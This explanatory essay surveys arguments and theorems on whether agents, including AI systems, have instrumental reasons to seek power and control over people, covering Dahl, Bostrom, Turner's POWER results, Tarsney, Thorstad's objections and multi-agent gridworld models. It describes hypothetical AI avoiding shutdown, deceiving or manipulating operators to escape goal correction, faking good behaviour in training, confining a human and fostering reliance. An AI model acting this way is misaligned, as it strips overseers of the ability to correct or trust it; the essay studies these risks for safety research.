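# Instrumental incentives to influence and control people

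## What does it mean to control people, and why might many goals call for it?

An actor has an instrumental incentive to influence people when changing what they believe, want or do would help it reach some other goal. Actors with very different goals can share this incentive. A charity that wants to end malaria needs donors to give and villagers to sleep under nets. A company that wants to sell soap needs shoppers to choose its bar. A dictator who wants to stay in office for life needs soldiers to obey and nearly everyone else not to resist. Political writers noticed this pattern centuries ago. Since the late 2000s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether a program with a harmless purpose might also have reason to influence people.

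A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to another goal. The charity's final goal is fewer deaths from malaria, and getting donations is an instrumental goal. A company or program can "want" something in this sense without feeling anything, as long as it picks its actions by how well they serve the goal.

### Influence and control

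*Influence* is any change that one actor brings about in what another believes, wants or does. *Control* is influence reliable enough that the influencer decides what the other person does. The political scientist Robert Dahl used the two words interchangeably in *The Concept of Power* (1957), but his measure of power shows the difference well.

Dahl starts from two street scenes. A man stands on a corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, and nobody would credit him with power over them. Then a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight on orders them to turn, and they turn. The policeman does have power. A has power over B, on this view, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. If w is some act of A's and x is B's response, the amount of A's power is

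M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w),

the probability that B does x when A does w, minus the probability that B does x when A does not. In Dahl's invented example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him if he does not read it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. A president whose television appeal lifts the chance of a tax increase in the Senate from 0.1 to 0.4 has an M of 0.3. Any M other than zero is influence. Control begins somewhere near 1, where the outcome turns on what A chooses and hardly at all on what B would have preferred.

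Each number measures control over only one kind of response. Dahl controls what Jones reads over the holiday, but not how he votes. Nor can we simply add these numbers to compare overall power. Dahl can get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, while the New Haven police can stop about half of the drivers who park near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thinks it would be arbitrary to say which of them has more power. The same problem arises in comparing a website that slightly influences a billion people with a prison that controls a thousand people almost completely.

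### Four ways to get people to act

In an *exchange*, the influencer offers people something they want in return, such as a wage, a discount, or a seat in the cabinet. In *persuasion*, in the narrow sense, the influencer gives them reasons and evidence. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through deception or emotional pressure. *Coercion* is influence by force or by the threat of making someone worse off.

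El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw similar distinctions for AI systems that produce text, though their scheme leaves out ordinary exchange. They count an output as manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception is one form of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a person by playing on their fear without creating any false beliefs. They also concede that manipulation is hard to separate from honest persuasion in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body.

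Exchange and coercion differ in how they affect a person's *outside option*, the best they can get by refusing or leaving. An offer leaves the outside option unchanged, while a threat makes it worse. The distinction is harder to apply when someone's outside option is already dreadful. For example, the only employer in a mining town can set harsh terms without threatening anybody. El-Sayed and colleagues have a separate category, exploitation, for influence that takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

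These means tend to give different amounts of control. An influencer who uses only honest persuasion depends on the facts. The charity can persuade villagers to use nets because nets work, and would find this much harder if they didn't. In an exchange, the influencer depends on the price. Manipulation and coercion depend less on either, which is presumably why people think of them first when they hear "control". But exchange can also give a lot of control, since a good enough wage can determine what someone does all day.

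### Power to do things and power over people

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". This is power *to* do things, and it includes strength, prudence and money. It also includes other people. Having servants or friends is power because they are "strengths united", and the greatest human power is that of a state in which most men have joined their powers in one person by consent. Hobbes saw that people can hurt as well as help. Riches are power if their owner is generous, since he can use them to gain friends and servants, but a miser's riches expose him to envy and do not defend him.

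Dahl wrote about power *over* people. It is often part of the power *to* do things, as it was for Hobbes, but an agent can have one without much of the other. A farmer who digs a well can water more crops but gains no power over anyone. A junior prison guard has a great deal of power over the inmates but can do very little with it for his own ends. So an argument that every agent wants power to do things does not by itself show that every agent wants power over people.

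Dahl's examples are all about conduct, such as turning, reading and voting. In 1974 the social theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can also shape people's desires. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes his view that the "supreme exercise of power" is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". Shaping desires is useful to an actor with a goal because people who already want what it wants don't have to be guarded or bribed. This kind of power is also the hardest to observe. When there is no open conflict, an outsider cannot readily tell whether people are content or whether someone has taught them to be.

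### The convergence thesis

Hobbes argued that people who already have power may seek more to secure what they have, rather than out of greed. A man "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he has without acquiring more, so even kings, whose power is greatest, try to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. On this account, people may seek power even if they don't enjoy it, because it protects whatever else they care about.

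The modern version doesn't assume that the agent is human. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These are tendencies to improve themselves, keep their goals from being altered, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His stock example, which he also used in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged, and a reason to get more computing power, because that would help it play better. It has these reasons even if nobody programmed it to fear death or love money. The argument assumes only that space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

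The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that, if achieved, would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit on what its final goal could be. Together, the two theses suggest that an observer could guess some of a very capable agent's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

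Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. The example also shows that a convergent goal can depend on circumstances, because people file to avoid the trouble that follows if they don't, and they would no longer have that goal if there were no tax office.

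Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. It does not include control of people. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even power in general has little explicit role in the two papers. Later writers grouped the separate items under "power", and it is disputed whether theorems support their view.

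People have a minor place in the argument. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects systems to take resources that others hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A short summary of the thesis on the economics site Econlib (2016) lists persuading the system's programmers alongside self-improvement and control of resources. But these are applications of the thesis, and they hold only if people have what the agent needs or are able to stop it. Bostrom's own picture of unlimited resource acquisition is a stream of self-copying probes that spread through uninhabited space until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach, and such a project could be completed without any human following an order. To conclude that controlling people is useful, one therefore has to show that people stand between the agent and its goal,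 as well as that resources are useful.

### Why people matter to almost any goal

For any actor that has to work among human beings, they usually do, and for three reasons.

People are useful because they can provide labour, money, votes, knowledge and permission. The charity cannot hang nets without staff, and a dictator who had to do his own policing would soon lose power. Even Omohundro's chess robot would benefit from money to hire chess tutors.

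People can also obstruct a goal. A roboticist can shut off a robot, a regulator can ban a product, and a crowd can protest against a ruler. The people who run an AI system can change its goals as well as stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, consider a system whose operators made a mistake when they specified its goal. If the operators find the mistake, they will correct it, which makes the system less likely to achieve its current goal. The system could therefore have an incentive to deceive or manipulate them.

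Finally, people compete for the same things. Two charities want the same donor's fifty pounds, and a factory owner wants the land on which a village stands. This can happen without any ill will, or even any interest in the people involved. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that an agent that does not care what happens to a region still has a use for the matter and energy in it, and their formal model supports this for the simple agents it describes.

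Not all of these reasons call for control. An actor that needs people's labour needs them alive, able to work and at least grudgingly willing. One that only fears obstruction can be satisfied if people do nothing, or don't know what it is doing. An actor competing for land can outbid a rival, avoid him or drive him off without directing what he does afterwards. The case for control in the full sense is strongest where people are useful and able to refuse, because the actor then wants their active service but cannot count on it.

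Control is only one way to get what one wants from people. Nearly any goal that gives an agent a reason to control a nurse also gives it a reason to pay her. Benson-Tilsen and Soares report an argument by Mark Waser, an AI researcher, that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Waser is right that most goals give an agent reason to trade, but that reason lasts only while trade is the better option. The agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model cooperate only while they gain more that way than by taking what they want. The convergence argument therefore establishes that most actors have some use for influence over people, but not how they will seek it, which depends on how the benefits and drawbacks of each method compare.

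### Incentive, capability and propensity

An actor has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would serve the actor's goal. *Capability* is whether the actor can do it, and *propensity* is how often it does. An actor can have an incentive without the capability, or have both and still not act. The soap maker would profit if every shopper forgot the names of its rivals, but it has no way to make them forget. It could easily print a false claim about germs on the packet, but whether it does depends on fines, its reputation, its managers' consciences and whether anyone has thought of it.

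Whether an actor has an incentive to influence people, whether it can, and how often it tries are questions that need different evidence. Evidence of an incentive comes from modelling the actor's choice or measuring its net gain when people's behaviour changed. Evidence of capability comes from observing what happens when the actor tries. If researchers instruct an AI system to change volunteers' minds and it succeeds, they learn that it can persuade people, but not how often it would try to without being asked. To learn that, they have to give it some ordinary task, leave the choice of means open, and count how often it tries to influence people. Such attempts are harder to count in firms and governments, because manipulation that works well tends to produce few complaints, and investigators depend on leaked documents, court records and the accounts of people who left.

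The convergence thesis is primarily a claim about incentives, and an agent may not act on an incentive it has. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for a designer, a law or a competing goal to prevent the action. Bostrom is more cautious still. He notes that even when an agent has convergent reasons and recognizes them, its behaviour may be hard to predict, since it may find ways to serve those reasons that no observer has thought of. Controlling behaviour also doesn't prove that an agent has an instrumental incentive to control people. A manager who bullies his staff in ways that harm the firm shows a propensity for control that the firm's goals don't explain.

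## Have theorems shown that most goals favour gaining power?

Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of final goals, and both he and Omohundro defended it with informal arguments. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove versions of it, which required them to define power exactly and decide how to count goals.

An invented example shows how the counting works. An agent can either commit to outcome A or keep a choice between outcomes B and C. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes treats each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. The agent commits if its favourite is A and keeps the choice if its favourite is B or C. So two thirds of the possible goals favour keeping the choice, whatever A, B and C are.

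### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this kind of counting. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an agent that learns from rewards. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues ask what the optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

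Their running example is a junction with three exits. One exit leads to a dead end, which stands for shutdown. The left exit leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in one indefinitely but must leave the other after one step. The right exit also leads to a room with two states, but the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The agent can't return to the junction after leaving it.

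To measure how good a position is for an agent with an unknown goal, they average over goals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state. V\*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect from s onwards if its goal were the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like a reward per step, so the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

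Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent has to take the one reward there. In the right-hand room, POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the left-hand room, it is about 0.58 for a very patient agent, which can be in the second state at most half the time.

These figures depend on D. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues used symmetry to get a claim that doesn't depend on the choice of D. Suppose we pair each state in the left-hand room with one in the right-hand room and swap the rewards within each pair. If a goal made going left strictly better before the swap, going right is strictly better after it, because the agent can do on the right everything it could previously do on the left, for the same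 rewards. No two goals become the same goal after the swap, so every goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left. For instance, a goal that gives equal rewards to the left-hand state where the agent can't stay and to its twin on the right favours right both before and after the swap.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to a count within groups of related goals. Each group, which Turner and colleagues call an orbit, contains every goal that can be made by rearranging one goal's rewards among the states. In every orbit, at least as many goals favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. The count gives every goal equal weight and does not predict which goal an engineer would write down or a training process would produce. Turner and colleagues note that some goals in an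 orbit may be more likely to occur than others.

The pairing argument requires the smaller set of options to fit inside the larger one, a condition that "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges is hard to satisfy. The paper also proves a version that applies to many more environments, for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run (γ = 1). In this version, only the places where an agent can end up matter. Shutdown leaves just one such place, so if the agent could instead settle in any of several others, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. For example, at one point in the video game Pac-Man, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while other directions leave thousands of final situations within reach. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

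However, the definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one road leads to three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. With uniform random rewards, the road to three destinations has more POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the better road for only a third of goals. POWER is an average, so it depends on how much an extra destination helps each goal, while the share of goals depends only on how many it helps.

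The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover finite environments that the agent can fully observe and in which it acts optimally, and most real tasks are not like that. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". It also does not yet give a formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from others, which would need a model with at least two agents.

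### What happens when options cost something

Getting and keeping power usually costs something. A fixed cost breaks the symmetry, since relabelling the outcomes doesn't move the cost to the other side. In the invented example, let the agent's utilities for A, B and C be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let keeping the choice cost c. The agent now keeps the choice only if the better of B and C beats A by more than c. The better of two uniform draws has probability density 2m at the value m, and the chance that A lies below m − c is simply m − c. The share of goals that favour keeping the choice is therefore

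∫ 2m(m − c) dm, from m = c to m = 1, which equals 2/3 − c + c³/3.

With no cost, this gives the original two thirds. At c = 0.2 it gives 47%, so most goals favour committing to A. The majority for keeping the choice open disappears at a cost of about 0.17, close to the average benefit of having the choice (2/3 − 1/2).

Having more options increases the share of goals that favour keeping the choice, but only up to a limit. If the agent could choose among nine outcomes instead of two, the share would be 90% when keeping the choice requires no sacrifice and 70% when it means giving up 0.2 units of utility. If it means giving up c units, the share can't exceed 1 − c, however many options there are. The share also depends on the stakes. If every utility lay between 0 and 0.1, no goal would justify giving up 0.2. So even an observer who knows nothing about an agent's tastes needs to know roughly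 how much the agent cares about the outcomes and how much it would have to give up for power.

### Theorems with different assumptions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give conditions under which every optimal strategy takes resources, rather than counting the goals that favour doing so. Their agent's universe is divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's state. It can move resources between regions. Suppose that the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, that taking resources from there yields at least as much as it uses up, and that those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

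They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one up. As long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it does not care about. They also prove that the agent interferes even in a region it cares about a little, if its gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

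The theorem is easy to prove, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and much depends on its premise that taking resources returns at least as much as it uses. The premise probably holds for sunlight falling on an empty desert. But if the region contains people who can fight back, hide or stop working, we want to find out whether seizing resources would return that much, and the theorem assumes that it would.

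Turner and colleagues assumed optimal agents, but real agents make mistakes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing some parameter can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The procedure isn't maximising anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. If the larger set of outcomes is the one that keeps an agent alive with options open, most settings of a retargetable decision-maker lead to that set. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the share of such settings grows with the power at stake.

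The theorem doesn't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable, such as a "stubborn" one that chooses A whatever its parameter. Turner argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable, which is plausible, since developers want one method that can produce systems for many tasks. But this shows only that developers could have produced many power-seeking systems by setting the parameters differently, and they don't set them at random.

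Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training by considering only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Training can therefore leave an agent's goal undetermined in situations it has not met.

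Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent that enters such a situation and can either shut itself down or carry on. If its goal makes shutdown the best action, shutdown must have a high reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of a state the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal, under which carrying on is better because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% if n is 9.

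They explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from those consistent with its training, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The last assumption removes nearly all the influence that training could have had. A system trained on a wide variety of situations would rarely meet one that cut it off so completely from its past. Their agent also receives the reward for shutdown only once, while in Turner and colleagues' model an agent in the dead end receives its reward at every step. Part of the tilt against shutdown therefore comes from how they model it.

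### Tarsney's four kinds of power

These theorems mostly assume that the agent adds up rewards step by step. To be more general, Tarsney uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in final outcomes. At any point in a tree, the agent can reach a set of *lotteries*, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes. The agent has more power when this set is wider.

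Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goal with a "random agent", which maximises its expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. Swapping utilities between outcomes gives an equally likely agent, and no other pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose one position ranks above another in power. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it will choose the higher position with probability 1. How convergent power is depends on the meaning of "a wider set", and he examines four meanings.

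| Kind of power | When position X ranks above position Y | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | X extends what Y offers in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

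Survival is usually a case of inclusion, because a dead agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a living agent can also do nothing. Free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Money is closer to a case of interiority, because it raises the chance of success in almost anything, though Tarsney admits that this takes much idealization.

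Real choices seldom look like this, because gaining one power generally means giving up another possibility. A politician who takes office gains influence but gives up a quiet life. Relabelling the outcomes lets us compare such positions by how much an agent can bring about, regardless of which things. The choice between A and a pick of B or C is an example of this permuted inclusion. But the guarantee is weaker. Tarsney gives a case in which one option is a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The other option is a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option gives more power in the permuted sense, but an agent with random preferences takes it only half the time, because the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, however many lotteries the second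 option offers.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions so that random agents always lean towards the higher-ranked one. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Both agents want power, but of different kinds, so an observer with no idea which type is more common can't tell which position a random agent will choose.

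This uncertainty shrinks as an agent gets close to *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, and an agent that could gain it might make large sacrifices or take large risks to do so, unless its prospects were already good. The theorems predict much less in a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope to get close to absolute power and pursuing power is dangerous. Firms and governments are in that situation now, so the theorems' strongest predictions apply to an extreme case that nobody has observed rather than to the actors whose behaviour we can study.

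### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has raised a different worry about these proofs, which is that one can define power so that its usefulness is true by definition. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his own results are elementary but not empty. He defines power without reference to what the agent wants, whereas Gallow's remark concerns the ability to achieve one's own ends. Tarsney's results also imply that agents may take risks to become more powerful, and they bring survival, information and resources under a single concept.

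The reply meets the charge of triviality but is less effective against Gallow's positive argument, which Thorstad summarizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Gallow also finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to favour keeping options open, but he doubts that disempowering humanity would keep them open, since it could leave fewer others to interact with. He concludes that deriving a dangerous desire for power requires more substantial assumptions about what the agents want.

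Thorstad himself objects that the usual statements of instrumental convergence conflate several claims. *Goal realisation* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

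Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal realisation is true of him and money. Goal pursuit is also true up to a point, since he hopes to be paid every month. But the extreme version of goal pursuit is false of him, because an agent with several goals won't sacrifice all the others to one. Most people also find ruling the world rather unappealing.

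He then raises three objections to Turner and colleagues. They prove a result about avoiding shutdown, which he thinks matters only once an agent is already doing something people want to stop. The result would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try.

Next, he invents Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If designers replace the shutdown state with a big enough Dreamland, the counting argument implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see all those sheep-counting states as much the same, but then they can't conclude much from counting states. Likewise, in the example with A, B and C, if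 B and C are a red car and a blue car and the agent doesn't care about colour, the share of goals that favour keeping the choice falls from two thirds to a half.

Lastly, Thorstad argues that the number of value functions favouring an act has little bearing on whether a particular agent will do it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a man who likes robbing old ladies. Listing further crimes against her would add many more swapped value functions that favour crime, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. His values come from his upbringing and capacity to learn, not from luck. He thinks an AI system with a good capacity for moral learning and reasonable training would be in a similar position.

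He supports this with a small test. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. But a system's answer to a question about its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task.

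### What defenders can answer

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's work suggests a reply to Thorstad's bank robbery example. Their agent interferes with a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough, so a scruple protects people only while it outweighs what the agent could gain by ignoring it. Thorstad himself says that he sometimes bends his scruples, and an AI system that could gain far more than one bank's money might have correspondingly stronger reasons to drop its own. The reply works against scruples of limited weight, but fails for an agent that treats some acts as forbidden however large the gain, or whose other goals have modest limits. The theorem doesn't show which kind of agent developers will build, because that depends on training.

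Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume random goals. He supposes that a system plans strategically and that something is wrong with its objectives. Since power helps with most objectives, the system will by default have incentives to seek power. This version avoids the old-lady objection because it doesn't depend on faulty objectives being the most likely kind. Carlsmith still needs a separate argument that systems will have faulty objectives, and he allows that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power if people actively try.

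Others argue that training could make the problem worse. Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), describe a system with harmful long-range goals that behaves well under supervision to avoid being penalised. The high rewards it earns reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. If this is right, a good record in training is less reassuring than Thorstad suggests. But the argument assumes that the system already has harmful goals, and explains only how they could survive training.

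Defenders can't rely only on our ignorance of future systems' goals. Tarsney remarks that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to intrinsically dislike seeking power than to like it. However, developers try to produce the dislike and users choose between products, so the goals of real systems aren't random. Tarsney grants this, and says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything close to random.

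Only the claim about goal realisation holds up, and in a qualified form. For agents that plan well and care about the wider world over a long period, positions with more options serve more goals, provided that the options differ in ways the agents care about and that the agents don't have to give up too much to get them. Nobody has derived goal pursuit from this without adding assumptions about how agents get their goals, and the catastrophic version needs even stronger assumptions. How many possible goals favour power matters less for firms and governments, because we know roughly that a firm wants profit and that a ruler wants to stay in office. We can therefore ask directly whether influence over people would help them and what they would have to give up for it.

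## Why would an agent want power over other people in particular?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney are about one agent choosing among its own options. Other people, if they appear at all, are part of the environment, like the weather. The theorems can show that an agent has a reason to want more time or money, but not that it gains when somebody else has fewer options. Stavrianos, a researcher whom Turner mentored, described the idea that most sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources as still an intuition, and wrote that it wasn't clear how to formalise it.

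To make progress on this question, we need models with at least two agents. In some, the second agent shares the first one's space and may get in its way. In others, the second agent is a person with the authority to stop the first, which changes the first agent's incentives a good deal.

### Two agents on a grid

Turner and colleagues' POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended it to two agents, one representing a human and the other a much more capable AI. At each step, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell on a grid or stays put.

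The human learns first. While the AI moves at random, the human finds the best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals. Harris and Suo then freeze these policies and let the AI find its best policy for each of its own goals, given what the human will do. Finally, they work out how much reward each agent collects from each joint state (a pair of positions), averaged over all the pairs of goals. For the human, this gives

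POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)].

Here s is the joint state, R_H(s) is the human's reward in that state, and V_H(s, γ) is the discounted total reward the human collects from s onwards when both agents follow the policies they learned. The AI's POWER has the same form. The human learned its policy before the AI started to optimise and never revises it, so V_H is not the best total the human could achieve.

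The smallest world is a 3×3 grid, which has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. When both agents have identical goals, they receive the same rewards at the same time, so they have equal POWER in every joint state and the correlation between their POWER is 1. The human does slightly better when the AI has the better position. The human's POWER is 0.914 when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.921 when they swap places. The AI is the better optimiser and has the same goal, so the human benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

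Who holds power can matter even when agents share a goal. Li and Dennis point out in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained together only to maximise a common reward can end up with power concentrated in one of them. If that agent fails or turns hostile, all of them lose most of their reward.

When Harris and Suo draw the two agents' goals independently, the agents' rewards are uncorrelated, but the correlation between their POWER is about −0.5. Joint states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The human's POWER is highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and it falls as the AI gets more options.

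The AI's POWER on this grid hardly depends on where the human stands. Harris and Suo think this is because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The correlation is negative because the AI's freedom harms the human. It isn't evidence that the AI gains by restricting the human, since an agent can harm somebody without having any use for power over them.

In a mixed case, the agents had identical goals some of the time and independent goals the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero once the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. That figure depends on how the goals were mixed, and correlation is a crude measure of agreement. An AI and a human could agree about most situations even if the AI's favourite was the human's worst, and a capable AI would aim for that one.

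### The corridor

The larger world is a maze of 31 cells with junctions, corridors and dead ends, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The agents' goals are independent throughout. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents look. A reward two steps away counts for 1% of an immediate one when the discount factor is 0.1, while at 0.99 even a reward a hundred steps away counts for more than a third.

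Harris and Suo also varied whether the agents could get in each other's way. At first the agents could share a cell and pass through each other. Harris and Suo then added a no-overlap rule, which forbids sharing a cell and reduces the number of joint states to 930. The correlations between the two agents' POWER were as follows.

| | Agents may share a cell | No-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
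| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule makes short-sighted agents less opposed. In one joint state, the AI stands in a corridor cell right beside the human, and in another it stands at a junction further off. Without the rule, the human has more POWER in the first state (0.680) than in the second (0.653). With the rule, the AI beside the human blocks one of the human's moves, so the human has less POWER in the first state (0.640) than in the second (0.651). The AI loses a move too, so both agents do better at a distance, and this common interest offsets part of the conflict.

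For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the opposition worse because the maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. When the human is in one of two cells in that corridor and the AI is close enough to the exit, the AI can shut the human in. The human's POWER is much lower in those two cells, and the AI's POWER is higher in these joint states than anywhere else in the maze. Here the AI gains from power over the human, even though its goal was not chosen to oppose the human's.

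The advantage appears only if the AI looks far enough ahead. When Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, the advantage emerged fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. Blocking the exit also restricts the AI's own movement, because it has to stand there. One of the researchers, replying to a reader of *Summary of the sequence*, the first part of the series, explained that the AI does better by keeping its own options open than by confining the human, but that being able to confine the human is still valuable to it.

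Patience plays a similar role in a model with no walls. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. The person follows the advice some share of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some messages increase that share. Oberman measures the person's power separately for each goal they might have, as what they could still guarantee themselves whatever the adviser said, so he doesn't need to average over goals. If the adviser's reward depends on the person's approval in each round, making the person more reliant means giving up some reward early for more later, which is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the optimal adviser never does this in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen.

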